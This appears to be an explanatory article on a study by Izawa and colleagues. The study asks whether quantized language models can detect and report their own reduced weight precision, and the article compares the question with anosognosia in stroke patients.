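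The researchers quantized four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They then asked the original and quantized versions whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights had. They used 240 versions of the questions so that the order of the options would not decide the result. The 8-bit models answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit models reported quantization more often, but others did not, and the answers varied widely with the rounding method. Izawa and colleagues attribute these changes to generally worse performance, not to awareness of the damage.

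Showing the models their own text did not help, although video replay has helped some paralysed patients. The text contained very little evidence to notice. A classifier correctly identified whether the text came from a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit model slightly less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

A probe, however, could identify the precision almost perfectly from a model's internal activity at the end of a prompt, as early as the first altered layer. Izawa and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights, shared by all three versions of a model, to answer the question about bits. With these weights, the model answered with 100% accuracy. The prompts were identical for all three versions, so the answer had to come from the model's internal activity.

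But the trained models had not learned to recognise reduced precision in general. When the researchers used a rounding method not used in training, the 8-bit models all answered "16-bit". Even changing the settings of the method used in training made them much less accurate. They had apparently learned to attach the right label to a few particular patterns of activity. Singh and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they argue that privileged access is not enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, without representing anything about its own condition.

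Like a brain lesion, quantization is a lasting physical change that the system did not choose and has not been told about. Researchers can also compare the quantized model with the original, whereas examiners can rarely test patients before a stroke. But a stroke destroys tissue in one place and can spare the rest, while quantization makes nearly all of a model's weights slightly less accurate. Quantization may also leave hardly any deficit for the model to be unaware of, if an 8-bit version writes almost exactly what the original would have written.

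The questions also differ from those in the clinic. An examiner asks a patient whether she can raise her arm, not which artery in her brain is blocked, and nobody would diagnose anosognosia because she couldn't name the artery. Asking a model how many bits its weights have is closer to asking about the artery. It tests whether the model can identify its condition, and a model could fail this test and still predict its performance accurately. A model could also report correctly that it is 4-bit, perhaps because its instructions said so, and be unable to predict which tasks it would now fail.

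Izawa and colleagues acknowledge another difference, arguing that anosognosia results from damage to a working self-monitoring system, whereas language models probably never developed one for their own weights. A closer parallel would start with a model that accurately forecasts its success at arithmetic. Researchers could then reduce its precision until it often gets the sums wrong, and ask for new forecasts. If its confidence stayed as high as before, its forecasts would reflect the ability it had lost.
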